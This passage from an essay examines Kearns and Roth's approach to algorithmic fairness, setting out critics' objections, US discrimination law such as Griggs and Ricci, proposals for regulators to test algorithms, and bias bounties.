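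Critics often make the stronger claim that small improvements delay deeper reform. Narayanan is sympathetic but admits that this is "hard to test empirically". Hiring vendors seem to have gained good publicity from bias audits while avoiding scrutiny of whether their products work. That shows companies can exploit the idea of fairness, but it doesn't show that employers would otherwise have reformed hiring. To establish that fairness fixes delay reform, researchers would need to compare similar institutions that did and did not adopt one, and track what each reformed afterwards.

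Evidence also suggests that measurement can strengthen the case for deeper reform. Narayanan describes a survey in which Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays so harmful that detention would be justified only for someone extremely likely to commit a serious crime. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify such people.

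## Who chooses the definition, and what does the law allow?

Kearns and Roth divide the work so that scientists draw the trade-off curve and the rest of society picks a point on it. "This is where science has to stop and policy has to start," Kearns said in his Carnegie Council talk. The division fits Roth's observation that a conversation about fairness "immediately becomes political", and Kearns's view that the stakeholders in each application should settle the definition. At Brookings, Kearns said that algorithms should not help choose a definition, and that the choice is in some ways harder than the science.

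Roth's example of such a choice was the 2020 census. A committee would have to study plots of privacy against accuracy and pick a number. More privacy would mean worse data for social scientists and federal agencies. Roth said science could let people choose "with their eyes open", but could not supply the answer.

The census is an easy case because the choice belonged to a public agency with a legal duty to protect privacy. In business, the company that owns the algorithm usually chooses. Kearns gave the example of the advertisements Google shows for jobs in science and engineering. Removing racial bias from the choice of who sees them would make Google worse at predicting clicks and cost it revenue, so Google would have to decide whether to do it. People who never see the advertisements also have a stake in that decision, but they have no say in it under this method.

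### Choices that come before the curve

Someone has to choose the objective, the data, the groups to protect and the type of mistake that counts as harm before anyone can draw a curve. The curve compares only models that share those choices. Policymakers could have debated every point on a curve for the health-care product without learning that the product predicted the wrong thing.

Nicol Turner Lee, the sociologist who moderated the Brookings discussion, pressed Kearns and Roth on this. Scientists had told her that an automated decision is an improvement if it is 1% more accurate. That made her nervous, because a more accurate model can still lead to too many black people being jailed if they are already classed as risky in the data. She described the book's approach as "placing ethics on what's already imperfect".

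Kearns largely agreed. He described a loop in which the world produces data, an algorithm turns the data into a model, and the model's decisions change the world. He said that he and Roth work mostly on the middle of this loop, and that some of the hardest problems are at the ends. He gave the example of small-business loans in a poor neighbourhood, which may be risky partly because lenders have refused to make them for years. Lending there for a while might make the neighbourhood a good risk. He said a model could take this into account, but researchers had done little work on the problem. The example weakens his division of labour, because a scientist who treats the past loan records as given has already made a choice about that neighbourhood.

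The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Books to Read While the Algae Grow in Your Fur, April 2021* (2021), finds a political outlook in the method itself. He caricatures three schools of thought about ethics in machine learning. One sees no problem, another finds everything problematic, and a third asks "what penalty term should we add to the Lagrangian?" (A Lagrangian is a formula that turns a constraint into a penalty.) Shalizi sympathises most with the third school and thinks the book presents it about as well as anyone could. He compares its approach to technocratic American liberalism, in which private firms maximise profit and regulators stop them from dumping too much dioxin into the water supply.

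A fairness constraint leaves a lender free to decide what a good loan is, just as a limit on dioxin leaves a firm free to decide what to make. The method is therefore not neutral. Like much environmental and safety law, it limits the harm a firm does without changing the firm's purpose. It will satisfy people who accept that purpose and want the firm to do less damage.

Frank Pasquale often does not accept the purpose an algorithm is built for. In his Real Life essay *Odd Numbers*, which names neither Kearns nor Roth, he asks to whom algorithms should be accountable. If they are accountable to engineers, he expects the engineers to collect more data and build less biased algorithms. The public might also ask whether anyone should build the tool at all. His main example is facial recognition, which has made more mistakes on black faces. Researchers set out to equalize the error rates, which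 would make surveillance of black communities work better. Pasquale quotes the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who struggled to see why anyone would want to do this, given how much of the surveillance falls on those communities.

Pasquale says he has made the same mistake. In a 2016 talk about Uber, he discussed fairer treatment of drivers in the company's rating system but played down two larger issues: how closely a company may monitor its workers and how much of each fare it may keep. He thinks researchers who want companies to change learn to present their work as advancing the companies' goals. Kearns and Roth agree that there are some decisions algorithms should never make, but a trade-off curve doesn't include the option of not building the system.

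The philosopher Lily Hu, in Boston Review (2024), agrees that design choices are political but doubts that algorithms differ much in this respect from older ways of making decisions. She was reviewing *Algorithms for the People*, by the political theorist and British MP Josh Simons, and does not mention Kearns or Roth. Simons discusses a score that helps a Pennsylvania county screen reports of child abuse, and he imagines it displacing an empathetic caseworker who has studied the history of racism in the welfare system. Hu thinks this caseworker is idealised. The scholar Dorothy Roberts has described real caseworkers who ally with police and search family homes, rarely with a warrant. A county that keeps relying on caseworkers' discretion is also making a political choice.

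Hu's argument partly supports Kearns and Roth. She thinks algorithms make an institution's existing decisions easier to audit, and so to debate and change, which is close to their own case for precision. But she wants citizens to compare whole systems, human and machine, and they can't do that with a curve for one algorithm. She also doubts that citizens can win real control over these systems without fighting the companies that profit from them.

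### Is a fairness constraint a quota?

The lawyer Stewart Baker has the opposite worry. In Reason's *Ethical Algorithms*, which introduced his podcast interview with Kearns and Roth in December 2019, he wrote that he had long suspected much of the concern about bias was a way of "smuggling racial and gender quotas" into algorithms' results. He acknowledged that Kearns and Roth "may not agree with that formulation". He came away from the interview more sceptical that bias in AI is the problem people say it is.

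Whether he is right depends on the definition. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants for a loan, and 500 people in one group and 300 in the other would repay. A lender that wrongly refuses 10% of the creditworthy people in each group, and refuses everyone else, lends to 450 people in the first group and 270 in the second. This meets Kearns and Roth's usual constraint exactly, even though the groups get different numbers of loans. A rule that required equal numbers would be much closer to a quota, and some researchers study such rules. The formal approach at least makes a quota difficult to hide, because a designer who wants one has to write it down.

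### What discrimination law forbids

Kearns thinks American law often restricts the data used in a decision when it should regulate the results. His objections to hiding race from a model apply equally to laws that forbid lenders to use race, and at the Carnegie Council he called such a ban "a bad idea." It may have made sense in the 1970s, when lenders knew little about each applicant. He would replace it with a rule about results: "Use any data that you want. Don't racially discriminate."

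American courts recognise two kinds of discrimination, and Kearns's rule fits neither very well. The legal scholar Thomas Nachbar explains both in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021). Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race or another protected trait, either openly or through a neutral-looking rule adopted for that purpose. Disparate impact means that a practice excludes one group more than another, regardless of intent.

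A gap in results is only the start of a disparate impact case. The employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it, and the worker can answer that another practice would serve the employer as well with less impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the company required a high school diploma and a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black workers, and the company lost because it could not show that either was related to doing the job well. A trade-off curve encourages policymakers to weigh the size of the harm against the size of the benefit, but Nachbar points out that courts do not do this.

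Trying to avoid a disparate impact can be disparate treatment. New Haven threw out the results of a fire department promotion test because they left no black candidate eligible. White firefighters sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for them.

Nachbar mainly argues that fairness in law is a "side constraint", a term he takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A side constraint takes priority over the goal of an activity, but people need do nothing more once they have met it. Farmers must obey the law while they grow food, but a farm that tried to maximise fairness would no longer be run to produce food. He uses this argument to criticise computer scientists who treat fairness as something to optimise.

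The criticism applies only partly to Kearns and Roth, because they too minimise error within a limit. But they let policymakers loosen the limit when it raises error too much, and a side constraint in Nachbar's sense cannot be traded off in this way. They also constrain results, whereas discrimination law is mostly concerned with the reasons for a decision.

This difference matters when a company wants to repair a biased model. Nachbar separates the repair into two decisions. The company can usually reject the old model because of its racial disparities, since that decision affects everyone alike and applicants rarely have a right to any particular procedure. It must then choose a replacement that serves its business. It may hope that the new model will produce more balanced results, but Nachbar thinks the company breaks the law if it chooses the model for that purpose.

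On this reading, a designer who sets a racial fairness constraint could be legally liable even if the finished model does not use an applicant's race. The precision that Kearns and Roth value would give the plaintiff written evidence of the designer's racial aim and of how much the model was changed to meet it.

Nachbar acknowledges that legal scholars are divided and that *Ricci* was decided on unusual facts. His argument is about attempts to balance results by race, and a court might decide that equalising mistakes among qualified people is different. His rule is also hard to apply. A company could reject one model after another until it found one with balanced results, and he admits that nobody knows how many rejections would amount to an illegal plan.

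Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, support Kearns on the technical point. They cite an example from Turner Lee and her coauthors, in which a risk score must be the same for two defendants who differ only in sex. Judges may then release fewer women than men who are equally likely to reoffend, because the score has to ignore a real difference between the sexes. But Bambauer and Zarsky warn that a company that puts race or sex into a model runs "a significant legal risk", even if it does so to make the model fairer. A company that followed Kearns's advice today could be sued, though this does not refute him, because he was arguing for a change in the law.

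The law has since moved further from his position. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had unlawfully considered race in admissions. A college that used a separate line for each race, as in Kearns's example, would almost certainly lose in court. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules, the part of discrimination law closest to Kearns's idea of regulating results. The order did not repeal the employment statute, and workers can still sue. But a company with a biased model now faces less federal pressure to fix it, and a fix designed with race in mind is still risky.

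### When the law sets no priority

Often, no law settles which kind of fairness should come first. Bambauer and Zarsky imagine a court choosing among three risk scores. One is fairly accurate but overstates the danger posed by black defendants and by men. Another makes equal errors across groups but more errors overall. The third matches the accuracy of the first and the equal errors of the second, but it needs more sensitive personal data. Bambauer and Zarsky find that official guidance on AI promises accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias without ranking them, so a critic can always find some way in which a system is unfair. A medical journal article, for example, criticised one set of heart-risk scores for placing black patients in lower-risk categories and another set for placing them in higher-risk ones.

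They also call Kearns and Roth's contrast between accuracy and fairness "misleading". They count accuracy as one kind of fairness among several, because an inaccurate score treats similar people differently. This improves Kearns and Roth's vocabulary more than their method, which would produce the same curve under a different label. But it does correct the impression that only the company gains from accuracy, since an inaccurate score can also keep a defendant in jail.

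Bambauer and Zarsky conclude that where the law sets no rule, almost any carefully considered and documented trade-off should be "fair enough". Developers would know what was expected of them, and critics could still challenge a system that was needlessly biased or inaccurate. But developers would still choose the trade-off, and Pasquale objects to leaving that choice to them.

### Letting regulators test the algorithms

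Kearns and Roth would give public agencies more power than that. In Brookings' *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation*, they propose that regulators test companies' algorithms continuously. An agency could do this without the code by submitting carefully designed cases and comparing the results, for example to see whether Apple's credit card gave women lower limits than men. They contrast this with the $5 billion fine that the Federal Trade Commission imposed on Facebook for privacy violations that newspapers had uncovered. That settlement relied on new committees and procedures, with almost no technical means of checking that anything had changed.

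Kearns and Roth expect companies to object that access would expose trade secrets. They would therefore give it only to regulators, and only for legal purposes, as already happens in finance. American financial regulators see trading data detailed enough to reveal a hedge fund's strategy, but they may not use it to start a rival fund. Kearns and Roth also accept that a test can reveal a disparity without showing who is to blame. One study found that Google showed advertisements for science and engineering jobs to men more often than to women, partly because advertisers were willing to pay more for women's clicks.

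Microsoft funds the Brookings programme that published the proposal, and Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google support the institution. Pasquale worries about this kind of connection. But the proposal would subject those companies to a kind of scrutiny they usually resist, so it is poor evidence that their money shaped the argument.

At the Brookings event, Roth gave a good reason to make testing compulsory. New York regulators had told him that many lenders have the data to check for sex discrimination but choose not to, because a plaintiff could obtain the findings in a lawsuit. As long as testing increases a company's legal risk, voluntary audits will miss the companies that most need them.

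Turner Lee asked who would do this work, since governments employ few people with the necessary skills. Kearns and Roth agreed that the agencies would have to hire very different staff, but Roth said they had no particular expertise in how to bring that about. Turner Lee also warned that few people of colour earn degrees in science and engineering, so if agencies recruited from those fields, both the designers and the regulators might have little in common with the people the algorithms are used to judge. Keshia Ashe, an engineer in the audience, urged Kearns and Roth to press technology companies to hire more women, people of colour and disabled people.

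Another member of the audience, Vikram Chiruvolu, had worked as both a computer scientist and a psychotherapist. As a therapist he had to follow a code of ethics or lose his licence, but as a programmer he had never signed one. Roth doubted that signing a code would help, because an engineer who makes a small change to Facebook's news feed can rarely foresee its effects. Chiruvolu replied that even when a company knows its mortgage model discriminates, its engineers are free to ignore it. Kearns thought the law should put pressure on companies by making them audit their models and fix the problems they find.

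Judith Hellerstein asked about errors in personal data that people cannot correct. Roth wanted people to have a right to see the data behind a decision, as they already do with credit reports. Kearns agreed, but warned that such checks would reduce the speed that makes automated decisions attractive.

Nachbar would rely on lawsuits instead. He argues that if employers cannot escape liability by blaming a machine, they will make sure they can explain its decisions, and nobody needs to inspect how it works. But a rejected applicant seldom knows how the algorithm treated everyone else. A regulator that can run thousands of test cases could find a pattern that no applicant would notice. It would still need a legislature to say which disparities are unlawful, so the proposal for regulatory testing moves the choice of definition towards public institutions without settling it.

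### Letting outsiders find the harm

Kearns and Roth later proposed a way for members of the public to identify harmed groups. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022), written with Ira Globus-Harris, they adapt the "bug bounties" that software companies pay to people who find security flaws. A participant submits a rule that picks out a group, together with a model that makes fewer errors on that group than the company's current one. A program checks the claim on data the participant has not seen. If the check confirms the improvement and the group is large enough, the system starts using the new model for that group. If the change increases errors for a group that someone identified earlier, the program goes back to a previous version of the model for that earlier group.

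This means the company has one less political choice to make, because nobody has to list the protected groups in advance. It also avoids a trade-off between groups, for the same reason that two lines worked better than one in the admissions example. But that creates the same legal difficulty, because if a participant defines a group by race, the improved system has to use race when it makes decisions.

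The company also makes the most important choices: whether to hold a bounty, which data participants receive and what the model should predict. A bounty for the health-care product would have rewarded people for finding groups whose costs it predicted badly, so participants could have searched for racial bias and still missed the harm that Obermeyer and colleagues found.
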